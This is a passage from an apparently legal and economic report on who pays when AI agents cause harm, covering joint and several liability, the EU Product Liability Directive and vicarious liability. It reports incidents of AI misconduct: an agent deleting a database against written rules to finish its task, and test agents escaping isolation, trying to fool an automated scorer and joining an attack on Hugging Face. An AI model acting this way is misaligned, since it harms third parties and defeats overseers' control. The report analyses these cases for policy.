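Suppose a court awards a victim $1,000,000 and assigns 30% of the responsibility to the model provider, 50% to the tool vendor and 20% to the deployer. As before, the vendor has only $100,000.

1. The victim collects the full $1,000,000 from the model provider and has no further part in the matter.
2. The model provider claims contribution of $200,000 from the deployer, which pays, and $500,000 from the vendor, which hands over the $100,000 it has.
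3. That leaves a shortfall of $400,000. Depending on the law, the model provider bears all of it, or the court divides it between the two solvent firms in proportion to their shares, here 30 to 20.

| Rule | Model provider pays | Tool vendor pays | Deployer pays | Loss left with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Joint and several, payer bears the shortfall | $700,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
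| Joint and several, solvent firms share the shortfall | $540,000 | $100,000 | $360,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, no contribution | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the payer bears the shortfall, who loses the money depends on whom the victim happens to pursue. If the victim collected from the deployer, the deployer would be $600,000 out of pocket, although the court gave it the smallest share of the responsibility. Dividing the shortfall removes this dependence on the victim's choice.

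Contribution rules vary too. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz 1998), a survey of the economic research, notes that courts usually set the shares either equally or by comparing each party's fault. Some areas of law allow no contribution. American price-fixers, for instance, cannot recover anything from their fellow conspirators.

### The case for the rule

Under proportionate liability, the victim bears the $400,000 that the vendor cannot pay, despite having done nothing wrong and having had no say in which vendor the chain used. Joint and several liability moves that loss to the other firms the court has held liable, which could have checked the vendor's finances before connecting to its tool.

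Like mutual surety, the rule also gives solvent firms a stake in their partners' conduct. A model provider could require the vendor to add an undo period or carry insurance, or it could prevent its model from using that tool.

A car rental business that loses its bookings overnight can hardly tell whether the model, the token or the interface caused the loss, because the firms have the logs and the contracts. Under joint and several liability, the firms can argue about their shares after the victim has the money, whereas under proportionate liability the victim has to pursue every firm and collect from each.

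Joint and several liability also makes a claim worth more to the victim. Kornhauser and Revesz give the example of a $100 loss, two equally responsible defendants and a 50% chance of winning against each. Under proportionate liability, the victim expects to recover $50. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100 by winning against either defendant. If the two chances are independent, the victim wins at least once 75% of the time, so the expected recovery is $75. Kornhauser and Revesz consider the higher recovery fair if the defendants are liable and the victim just has trouble proving it, but unfair if there is real doubt about whether they are liable. Both situations will probably be common in disputes over AI agents.

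David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk and policy, has proposed, as a stopgap, joint and several liability for developers, application providers and users. His proposal covers misuse, copyright violation and illegal discrimination. He also argues that if each company could be made to pay for all the harm, companies would want clear rules about what each must do to avoid liability, and would help regulators write them.

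*Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It would treat the most advanced models as products and authorise joint and several liability across the AI value chain. Some state legislators have proposed joint liability for developers and deployers, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who studied how mock jurors divide blame for AI harm, suggest limiting joint and several liability to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

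### Economic models of care

The economic theory began with the narrower question of whether it matters that some courts refuse contribution. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, found that it does not matter under negligence. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, restated the result and proved it in a short model.

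Two parties, X and Y, choose levels of care *x* and *y*, which cost them *w*<sub>x</sub> and *w*<sub>y</sub> per unit. The chance of an accident, *P*(*x*, *y*), falls as either takes more care, and an accident does damage *A*. The total cost to society is

*L* = *w*<sub>x</sub>*x* + *w*<sub>y</sub>*y* + *A* × *P*(*x*, *y*).

The court requires the levels of care that minimise this total, *x*\* and *y*\*. A party that meets its level owes nothing, and the parties that fall short pay *A* between them, in whatever proportions the law sets.

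- If Y takes due care and X does not, X pays for the whole accident. X's own costs then rise and fall with the total cost to society, so X cannot do better than *x*\*, and at *x*\* its liability disappears altogether.
- Both parties cannot gain by being careless. Between them they would bear their own costs of care plus the full expected damage. That sum cannot be less than the minimum of *L*, and the minimum of *L* is more than the cost of due care alone. At least one of them would therefore save money by taking due care, however the court split the damages.

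The running example gives the same result if all three firms can pay. If none of them takes care, they expect to owe $100,000 in total, while their precautions would cost $42,000 in total. However the $100,000 is divided, at least one firm would owe more than its precaution costs. That firm therefore takes care, and the same reasoning then applies to the firms that still do not.

This proof assumes that courts know the right level of care and can see what each party did. Golding relaxed that assumption and found that if courts make moderate errors that the parties cannot foresee, a suitable standard of care usually still exists however the damages are shared. If the parties know more than the court, rules with contribution can do better than rules without it. Firms in a chain of agents hold the logs, so they will usually know more than the court, which favours allowing contribution.

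*Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) compares the efficiency of different ways of dividing damages. In its model, two firms dump waste at one landfill, and their shares of the damages depend on how much each dumped. Under negligence, joint and several liability leads both firms to dump the right amount. Proportionate liability deters too little, because a careless firm pays only its own share and nobody pays the careful firm's share. In the running example, if the model provider were the only careless firm and its share were a third, it would expect to pay about $16,700 instead of $50,000, so it would skip its $20,000 precaution.

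That advantage depends on how the court divides liability. Many courts divide it by fault, so a careful firm owes nothing. If only one firm was careless, it owes everything under either rule, and the two rules give the same incentive as long as everyone can pay.

Under strict liability, the two rules give solvent firms identical incentives, and those incentives are too weak if damage grows faster than the activity that causes it. Suppose two firms each dump 10 tonnes, and the damage in thousands of dollars is the square of the total tonnage. The damage is $400,000, and the firms split it in proportion to their tonnage, so each pays half. If one firm dumps an eleventh tonne, the damage rises by $41,000. That firm's bill rises by only $31,000, and its neighbour pays the other $10,000.

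#### When a party cannot pay

Kornhauser and Revesz examined insolvency in a second paper, "Apportioning Damages among Potentially Insolvent Actors" (1990), and found that neither rule is always better. If one firm has nothing and the other is very rich, joint and several liability is better because the rich firm faces the whole cost of what it does. If the other firm is only moderately rich, the extra liability can make things worse by leading that firm to behave as if it were insolvent too, which they call a "domino" effect.

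This could happen with agents. Suppose a deployer has $600,000 and its only partner has no money. The deployer could reduce a possible harm from $1,000,000 to $700,000 by limiting how many records its agent can delete at once. Under joint and several liability, it would lose all $600,000 with or without the limit. Under proportionate liability with equal shares, it would owe less: $500,000 without the limit and $350,000 with it, so the limit would save it $150,000.

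Joint and several liability can make a precaution worth less to a firm only if the precaution reduces the size of the harm. A precaution that only makes the harm less likely is worth at least as much to the firm as it would be without the rule, because the firm loses at least as much whenever the harm occurs.

### The running example under strict liability

In the running example, all the precautions reduce the chance of harm, and only the vendor is poor. Suppose the three firms are strictly liable in equal shares and, under joint and several liability, the two solvent firms split whatever the vendor cannot pay. Each solvent firm then stands to lose $450,000, compared with about $333,000 under proportionate liability.

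| Precaution | Cost | Saving to a solvent firm that pays for it, proportionate liability | Saving, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool vendor's | $12,000 | $10,000 | $13,500 |
| Model provider's | $20,000 | $13,300 | $18,000 |
| Deployer's | $10,000 | $6,700 | $9,000 |

Under joint and several liability, as in a surety group with a poor vendor, either solvent firm gains by paying for the vendor's precaution but not by taking its own. The total cost is then $82,000. Under proportionate liability it is $100,000, because no firm acting alone gains enough from any precaution to pay for it.

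The two solvent firms might not pay for even the vendor's precaution. Each would gain $1,500 by paying for it but $13,500 if the other paid, so each has a reason to wait. An agreement to pay for all three precautions together would solve this. It would cut the firms' joint expected bill from $90,000 to $9,000 at a cost of $42,000, a net gain of $39,000. The deal would also be worthwhile under proportionate liability, but the gain would be only $18,000, leaving less to cover the cost of negotiating.

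If firms are liable only when they are at fault, the model provider and the deployer take their precautions, because a careful firm owes nothing. For the same reason, neither has a reason to care what the vendor does. The vendor stays careless, the chance of harm is 4%, and a victim can recover only the vendor's $100,000. The total cost is $70,000, which is lower than under strict liability, but the victim is much worse off.

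So the argument that solvent firms will vet their partners holds under strict liability, but under negligence it holds only if courts count a failure to vet as carelessness. If a court would hold a solvent firm negligent for connecting to a tool with no undo period, the firm would face an expected bill of about $36,000. It would then pay $12,000 for the vendor's fix, and all three precautions would be taken.

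### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU will soon apply joint and several liability to software on a large scale. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product (Article 4) and is therefore subject to strict liability. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (Article 2, as corrected in May 2026). Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

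The victim must still show that the product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. When judging this, courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will connect to it (Article 7), which matters a good deal for agents.

Article 8 sets out who can be liable:

- The manufacturer, which includes a firm that sells the product under its own name. For an AI agent this will usually be the agent builder.
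- The maker of a defective component, if the manufacturer integrated or connected the component, or agreed to someone else doing so. Components include digital services that the product needs for one of its functions, so both a model and a tool could qualify.
- If the manufacturer or component maker is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative. If it has neither, the company that warehouses and ships the product is liable.
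- Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.
- A distributor, and sometimes an online marketplace, that cannot name a liable firm in the EU or its own supplier within a month of the victim's request.

A deployer that only uses an agent is not on the list, although one that builds its own agent counts as a manufacturer. It is also unclear how the directive treats a tool that an agent finds on the open web. The tool is a component only if the agent's builder had control over the connection. Courts will have to decide whether letting an agent choose its own tools amounts to consent to the connection.

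If two or more of these firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable (Article 12). A firm cannot reduce what it owes by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage (Article 13), and it cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract (Article 15). The 1985 directive already made producers jointly and severally liable for the same damage, so the main changes for AI are that the new directive covers software and makes defects easier to prove.

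A firm that has paid the victim may pursue the other liable firms, but the directive leaves the division of the loss to national law (Article 14), with one exception for small software makers. A manufacturer that builds another firm's software into its product cannot recover from that firm if the manufacturer waived the claim by contract and the software firm was a micro or small enterprise when it first marketed the software (Article 12(2)). In the running example, the waiver would cost the solvent firms at most the vendor's $100,000. But it would protect the vendor from bankruptcy and so make it easier for small vendors to enter the market.

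The exception may matter little in practice, since it applies only if the manufacturer has already agreed to it. The German and Slovak drafts left it out, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026). Germany explained that ordinary contract law already allows such waivers.

A component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions (Article 11). A model provider could use this defence by arguing that the defect came from how the agent builder gave the model access to files and commands.

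The directive protects only natural persons, and only against death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work (Articles 5 and 6). It would cover almost none of the harm in the PocketOS incident. The rental businesses lost data used for work, and a customer who arrived to find no car had suffered none of the listed kinds of damage. A business harmed by another firm's agent will have to rely on contracts and ordinary national law.

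The directive also needs national legislation to take effect, and many governments are late. By August 2026 only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. A press release from Germany's governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the German parliament had passed its law in October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

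### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The United States has no comparable federal statute, but ordinary tort law applies to software unless a law exempts it, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of whether a victim's family could hold a supplier further up the chain liable.

Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, killed himself. She sued the company that made the app, its founders, and Google, which she said had contributed technology to the app. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead, including the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. In January 2026 Garcia and the companies told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether Google was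 liable.

The ruling makes it easier to bring a model provider into a case, but the provider would not necessarily have to pay all the damages. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most accident and product claims in 2006, so Google might have owed only its own share even if it had lost.

### Objections

#### The richest firm pays for other people's faults

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer defendant 98%. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant.

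Even when everyone can pay, the rule disproportionately burdens parties with small shares. Kornhauser and Revesz consider two defendants responsible for 25% and 75% of a $100 loss, where the victim has an independent 50% chance of winning against each. If both lose, each pays its own share, but a defendant that loses alone pays the full $100. The 25% defendant therefore expects to pay $31.25 and the 75% defendant $43.75, although the latter is three times as responsible.

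Contribution corrects the division of the loss whenever the other party is liable and can pay. If it cannot pay, making the victim bear the shortfall is no fairer, since the victim usually has even less responsibility than the rich defendant. The victim often bears some of the loss anyway. Kornhauser and Revesz found that solvent defendants never absorb an insolvent party's entire shortfall once one accounts for settlements and the chance that the victim wins only against the insolvent party.

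Some American states compromise by imposing full liability only on a defendant with more than half of the fault. This works badly for long chains, because the more firms a chain has, the less likely it is that any one of them has that much of the fault. In the award described earlier, the largest share was 50%, so no firm would be fully liable and the victim would be left $400,000 short.

A related complaint is that legislators go after whoever has money. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* makes this complaint about a US Senate bill that would hold AI providers liable for users' breaches of securities law unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. But the bill concerns whether providers are liable at all, so a critic could reject it and still accept joint and several liability among firms that are liable for their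 own conduct.

#### Settlements may be harder to reach

Joint and several liability discourages settlement if the victim's chances of winning against two defendants are independent. In the $100 example with equal shares, each defendant expects to lose $37.50 in court. Once one settles for that sum, the other faces a 50% chance of owing the remaining $62.50, or $31.25 on average, and so refuses to pay $37.50. If the victim would either win both claims or lose both, Kornhauser and Revesz find that the rule encourages settlement when litigation is cheap. Claims over one chain of agents will often depend on the same logs, which should make this problem smaller.

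#### Catastrophes would still exceed what the firms can pay

Making several firms liable for one loss increases the money available to the victim, but probably by less than a factor of ten, which is far too little for the largest harms. Joint and several liability helps most when one or two solvent firms can cover the loss.

#### Large firms may refuse to deal with small ones

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial interest in AI startups, warns in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* that broad liability for developers could leave the field to the richest companies. Joint and several liability adds to this worry because when one liable party can't pay its share, the others have to cover it.

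In the running example, with no precautions in place, the poor vendor costs the two solvent firms an expected $23,300 more between them than a rich vendor would, but with all three precautions the difference is only $2,300. A large firm therefore has much more reason to avoid careless small vendors than careful ones, which is what the rule is meant to achieve. But the firm has to tell them apart, and inspecting a small vendor costs roughly as much as inspecting a large one. If the inspection costs more than the vendor's business is worth, the large firm will turn away careful vendors too. Insurance would help a vendor that can get it.

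When agents of unrelated firms meet by chance, the firms cannot vet each other, so joint and several liability serves mainly to get the victim paid. Beforehand, a firm can only take its own precautions, such as limiting which tools its agent may call.

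## Making the deployer answer for its agents as an employer does

Joint and several liability applies only to firms that are liable in their own right. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's wrongful act even if the employer was careful. Applying this rule to AI would make the deployer liable for what its agents do in the course of its business.

### From Roman slave-owners to modern employers

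A Roman slave could act but could not own property or be sued, and the same is true of an AI agent. Roman law had several ways of making someone else pay:

- If a slave damaged a stranger's property, the owner had to pay for the damage or hand the slave over to the victim.
- Whoever took the profits of a ship answered in full for contracts that the ship's master made within the terms of his appointment, and also for theft or damage by the crew.
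- An owner could let a slave trade with a separate fund, the *peculium*. People who dealt with the slave could then claim from the owner only up to the value of the fund, plus anything the owner had gained from the deal.

The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital peculium for robots and software, which would cap what their owners could lose. In the running example, a fund slightly above $500,000 would be enough to make the deployer take its precaution, but a victim who lost $1,000,000 would recover little more than half. The Roman fund mainly covered contracts. A merchant could refuse to deal with a slave whose fund was small, but a stranger injured by an AI agent has no such choice.

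In the 1690s, the English Chief Justice John Holt extended masters' liability to careless acts by their servants that the masters had not ordered. Courts worked out most of the modern limits in the nineteenth century, often in cases about carts, carriages and buses.

### When an employer has to pay

An employer is vicariously liable if three conditions hold:

1. The worker committed a wrong, such as driving carelessly.
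2. The worker was an employee and not an *independent contractor*. The traditional test is control. An employer can direct how the work is done, while a contractor's client specifies only the result. The client usually does not answer for the contractor's carelessness, but it may be liable for choosing an incompetent contractor, and it cannot contract out of some duties, such as those attached to especially dangerous work.
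3. The worker was acting within the *scope of employment*, meaning roughly that the wrong happened in the course of the job.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what falls within the scope of employment. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked down a pedestrian on a street where the driver may have had no work to do. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the driver had made a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was on "a frolic of his own".

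An employer can be liable even when an employee disobeys orders. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus although his employer had given its drivers written orders not to. The company still had to pay because he was doing his job, though badly. By contrast, the UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who leaked the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues out of a grudge.

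The agent in the PocketOS incident looks much more like the bus driver than the auditor. It broke written rules when it deleted the database, but it did so to finish a task that PocketOS had given it. If a human employee had done this, the rules would probably not have protected the employer.

### The case for treating a deployer as an employer

The deployer decided to use an agent, chose which one, gave it a task and set its permissions. The deployer also keeps the profit or the saving in wages, so it is reasonable for it to bear the losses too. If a company could escape liability by replacing a clerk with software, the law would subsidise the replacement.

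The victim can also find the deployer easily. A car rental business knew that it had bought its software from PocketOS, but it may never have heard of Railway.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a proposal on a web forum, takes this argument furthest. It would make anyone who deploys a model liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves, under both criminal and civil law. One commenter added a good argument for dropping the fault requirement. Under negligence, a company that tests its model and finds a danger creates evidence against itself, so it has a reason not to test. If the company must pay for harm regardless of fault, it benefits from finding the danger.

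However, the proposal uses "deploy" in an unusual sense. It makes Anthropic responsible for a copy of Claude that Anthropic runs on Google's hardware, and exempts most people who only use a model. In the PocketOS incident, it would probably have made one of PocketOS's suppliers liable, whereas an employment rule in the usual sense would make PocketOS liable.

#### Sykes on when the principal should pay

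Alan Sykes, a law professor and economist, argued in "The Economics of Vicarious Liability" (1984) that it makes little difference whether a worker or their employer is liable if the worker can pay any damages and the two can bargain freely. A liable worker will want higher pay to cover the risk, so the business bears the same cost either way.

Making the employer liable matters when the worker cannot pay for the harm. If only the worker is liable, victims bear part of the loss, the business appears cheaper than it is, and neither the worker nor the employer has enough reason to prevent harm. Employer liability puts that cost back on the business. If the employer can observe how carefully people work, it can reward care and dismiss the careless. If it can't, it will still cut back on work that is not worth the risk, but the remaining work may be no safer.

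An AI agent is an extreme case of a worker who cannot pay damages, so Sykes's argument for putting the loss on the principal is strongest here, if the deployer can pay them.

Sykes turned to the scope of employment in "The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability" (1988), asking whether the business had made the wrong more likely. A delivery driver would not have hit that pedestrian without the delivery round. A shop assistant who attacks a personal enemy, however, might well have done so elsewhere, and holding the shop liable would make shopkeeping seem more dangerous than it is.

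By this test, the deployer answers for almost everything an agent does, because the agent does nothing outside its job. The exception is harm done when an attacker hijacks the agent with hidden instructions. If the attacker could just as easily have used many other agents to do the same harm, this deployment added little to the risk.

### Wrongs without a wrongdoer

An employer answers for wrongs its employees commit. Software is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong, so a deployer could argue that it has nothing to answer for.

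In "The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards, without looking for a state of mind. A court can compare what the agent did with what a reasonable person would have done in its place. If a rule depends on intention, the court can presume that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions. The people and companies behind the agent are then responsible for what it did. As Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents*, Ayres and Balkin think that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

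Holding the deployer liable as an employer is more workable than the forum proposal, under which a court would have to decide whether the AI itself had intent. If a careful clerk would have checked what was on a storage volume before deleting it, a deployer whose agent deleted it without checking would be liable on the same terms as an employer whose clerk did so.

*Acting with AI*, by Yiheng Yao of Stanford, sorts harmful steps by how they relate to the user's plan rather than applying one doctrine to every case.

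| Relationship | Example | Doctrine | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the user directs each step | A search query | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning: the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | An agent told to arrange a speaking slot at Davos agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer that set no spending limit; also the user, if the user knowingly gave the agent power to spend |
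| Joint planning: the user acts on the AI's advice | Lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The developer, if the system hid its uncertainty; otherwise the professional |
| Autonomous drift: the agent leaves the user's plan | A companion chatbot steers a vulnerable user towards self-harm | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer |

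A court would go through the agent's log step by step to check whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of smaller steps led from that goal to the harm, and whether the agent had permission. It would also check whether the agent should have asked for confirmation, as it should before doing anything that is irreversible or affects outsiders.

Yao's framework helps separate doing the assigned job badly from doing a different job. But its control test can produce the opposite result from an employment rule, because a user who states only a goal resembles the client of an independent contractor and so usually escapes liability for how the agent pursues it. Kolt quotes a warning from the philosopher Matthew Oliver that the operators of AI programs could then avoid liability by failing to control them. Yao partly guards against this by counting it against users if they knowingly give an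 agent wide autonomy. For a business, the employment rule still seems better, because the business decides how much freedom the agent has and should not reduce its liability by allowing more.

### What courts and legislators have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay for what its chatbot had told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to refund him. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this suggestion and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

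The tribunal held that Air Canada itself had been negligent in failing to make sure that its website was accurate, though people often cite the case as if the tribunal had treated the chatbot as an employee. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows that a court may have little need for vicarious liability when a customer has relied on a company's own website.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California applied the idea of agency to a supplier. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which screens job applicants for other companies, discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him sue Workday as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. In May 2025 she let the age claim go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40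 and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

The "agent" in *Mobley* is the company Workday, not its program, and the ruling makes Workday liable as well as the employers that used it. The ruling rests on federal employment discrimination statutes that define an employer to include its agents. A victim in an ordinary injury case could not rely on those definitions.

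Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not single out the deployer or make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was more at fault. PocketOS could not escape a claim in California merely because nobody told the agent to delete the database, but it could argue that Railway's interface was mostly to blame.

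A deployer could still use an agent's autonomy as a defence by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's digital regulator, has a partial answer, which is that a defendant in negligence generally needs to have foreseen only the type of harm, not the exact way it came about. A company that runs a trading agent may not expect the agent to steal from other people's accounts, but it should expect that the agent could lose people money. If the type of harm is truly new, the victim might still recover nothing in negligence. Vicarious liability would help only if the court did not require the agent to have foreseen that type of harm.

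### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking ability, intending to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Many of these agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others.

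METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had staff at OpenAI for only six days and had to rely on often unreliable AI tools for much of the analysis. The numbers are therefore approximate, but it is clear whose agents these were.

A court would not need to take on the huge task of working out what each of the 700 agents contributed, because OpenAI had supplied the models, launched the agents and set up the environment that was supposed to contain them. The court might decide that the agents were doing their assigned job by forbidden means, like the driver in *Limpus*, since the attack was meant to improve their score on OpenAI's test. If it saw the attack as a frolic, OpenAI could still be liable for its own carelessness in containing them. Both grounds would make the same company liable, so no rule for sharing the loss among firms is needed.

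California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the company's own conduct. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly. The state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

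The state seeks court orders, the surrender of profits, penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly. Returning that money is different from compensating Hugging Face for the break-in. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and anyone who suffered a loss as a result would need to bring their own claim.

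Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center use an older analogy, the law of dogs and wolves in medieval England. An owner answered for a dangerous dog, while a wolf had no owner and people tried to get rid of it. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the wolf problem, in which powerful agents operate without meaningful oversight and no one can be identified to hold responsible. The comparison fits the lack of oversight, but OpenAI was easy to identify, so the case is closer to that of a dangerous dog whose owner failed to confine it.

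### The running example with the deployer liable

Unlike OpenAI, PocketOS depended on other firms for its model and storage. Suppose the deployer in the running example is strictly liable for the whole $1,000,000 and can recover nothing from its suppliers. It adds its own check because doing so costs $10,000 and saves it $20,000. Whether its suppliers take their precautions too depends on whether the deployer can pay them to.

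| Precautions taken | Cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's only | $10,000 | 8% | $80,000 | $90,000 |
| Deployer's and tool vendor's | $22,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $72,000 |
| Deployer's and model provider's | $30,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| All three | $42,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $52,000 |

If the deployer can bargain with both suppliers, it will pay for all three precautions, because it receives the whole benefit. If it can bargain with neither, an 8% risk remains and the total cost is $90,000. A deployer would then give up an agent whose work is worth $70,000 more than its other costs, even though the work would be worthwhile with all three precautions in place.

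Under strict joint and several liability with equal shares, the total was $82,000. If the deployer alone is liable and can influence the vendor but not the model provider, the total is $72,000. Concentrating the loss on one firm therefore produces a lower total than spreading it, as long as that firm can influence at least one of the others.

### An employer's methods may not work on software

Employers get people to work carefully by paying, supervising and dismissing them. Kolt argues that none of these methods transfers easily to AI agents. Money and reputation do not by default motivate an agent. Many failures come from a lack of competence, which a penalty cannot fix. People cannot watch an agent that works much faster than they do, and a second AI that monitors the first may fail in similar ways. Even switching an agent off can be expensive if the business relies on it.

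This objection is weak because liability only has to motivate the deployer, not the agent. A deployer can give the agent a token with narrow powers or require a person to approve every deletion, and these limits do not depend on what the agent is trying to do. Kolt also supports liability. *Governing AI Agents* proposes placing it according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to pay for it. Kolt also recommends learning from the American rule that makes a principal liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an agent.

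The objection is stronger when applied to how much the deployer's precaution reduces the risk. If the agent in the running example works so fast that human reviewers approve most requests without reading them, the deployer's check might cut the chance of harm by half a percentage point instead of two. The check would then be worth $5,000, so a deployer would be right not to spend $10,000 on it, and more liability would not make it more effective. The report later compares who controls which precautions, which matters a good deal here.

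### When one firm's agent calls on another firm's agent

An employer's liability depends on a line of authority from the employer to the worker. Under the American rules that Kolt describes, a human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the principal has indicated consent, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. An AI agent can pass work to a stranger's agent it has just found. The deployer has not consented to this and cannot control how the other agent works, so that agent looks like an independent contractor. Jordi Weinstock, one of the Harvard researchers, told Farrar that an agent might distribute a task across thousands of subagents, and that no human could then easily reconstruct what happened.

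If all those subagents run under one deployer's control, the deployer can answer for them, as OpenAI could. If they belong to different firms, a court could hold that a deployer who turns on a setting that lets its agent call outside agents has consented to whichever ones it calls. This would give the deployer a reason to restrict the setting, but it would also make the deployer pay for harm caused by the agents of firms it had never heard of.

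A court could also hold two firms vicariously liable for the same act. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate flooded a factory while working under the direction of two companies. The English Court of Appeal held both vicariously liable because both had been entitled to control what he did, and it divided the loss equally between them. A deployer and an agent builder that both set an agent's permissions are in a similar position. But once two firms are liable, the law again needs a rule for what each owes the victim, and the employment analogy alone doesn't provide one.

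### Small deployers cannot change the model

A three-person company cannot retrain the model it uses and has little chance of negotiating special terms with the model provider. IMDA's working group of lawyers worried that stronger parties would disclaim responsibility at each step, leaving the risk with the customers who have the least bargaining power.

The problem remains even if deployers are willing to pay for a safer model. Suppose 1,000 deployers each face the risk in the running example, and the model provider could make the same four-point cut for all of them with one improvement costing $20 million. The improvement would save each deployer an expected $40,000, or $40 million in total. No single deployer would pay $20 million to save $40,000, and organising 1,000 of them to share the cost would be hard.

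Competition may help if deployers can tell which model is safer. A provider with a safer model could then charge each deployer up to $40,000 more, and would cover its costs if just over half of them paid the full amount. The law can also leave the provider liable for defects in its model or its own carelessness, so a deployer that has paid the victim can claim part of the money back. That gives the provider a reason to improve the model without a special contract, although the deployer has to prove its claim. Neither solution helps the victim if the deployer cannot pay.

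Private users are the hardest to fit into the analogy. The Australian man whose agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system was a deployer, but he had no business profits to pay for its mistakes and no staff to check its permissions. A legislature could apply the employment rule only to businesses and hold private users to ordinary negligence. The man would then be liable if he had told the agent to get him into the class by any means, but probably not if he had made an ordinary request through a product sold as safe for that purpose.

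## Making the model provider pay first

Under deployer liability, a model improvement that would protect a thousand deployers at once may go unfunded. Strict liability on the model provider solves this problem. Under full channelling, the provider bears the whole loss. Under a milder rule, the provider pays the victim first and can then seek repayment from a careless deployer or tool vendor. The prospect of having to repay the provider makes deployers and vendors much more careful.

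### Why the provider

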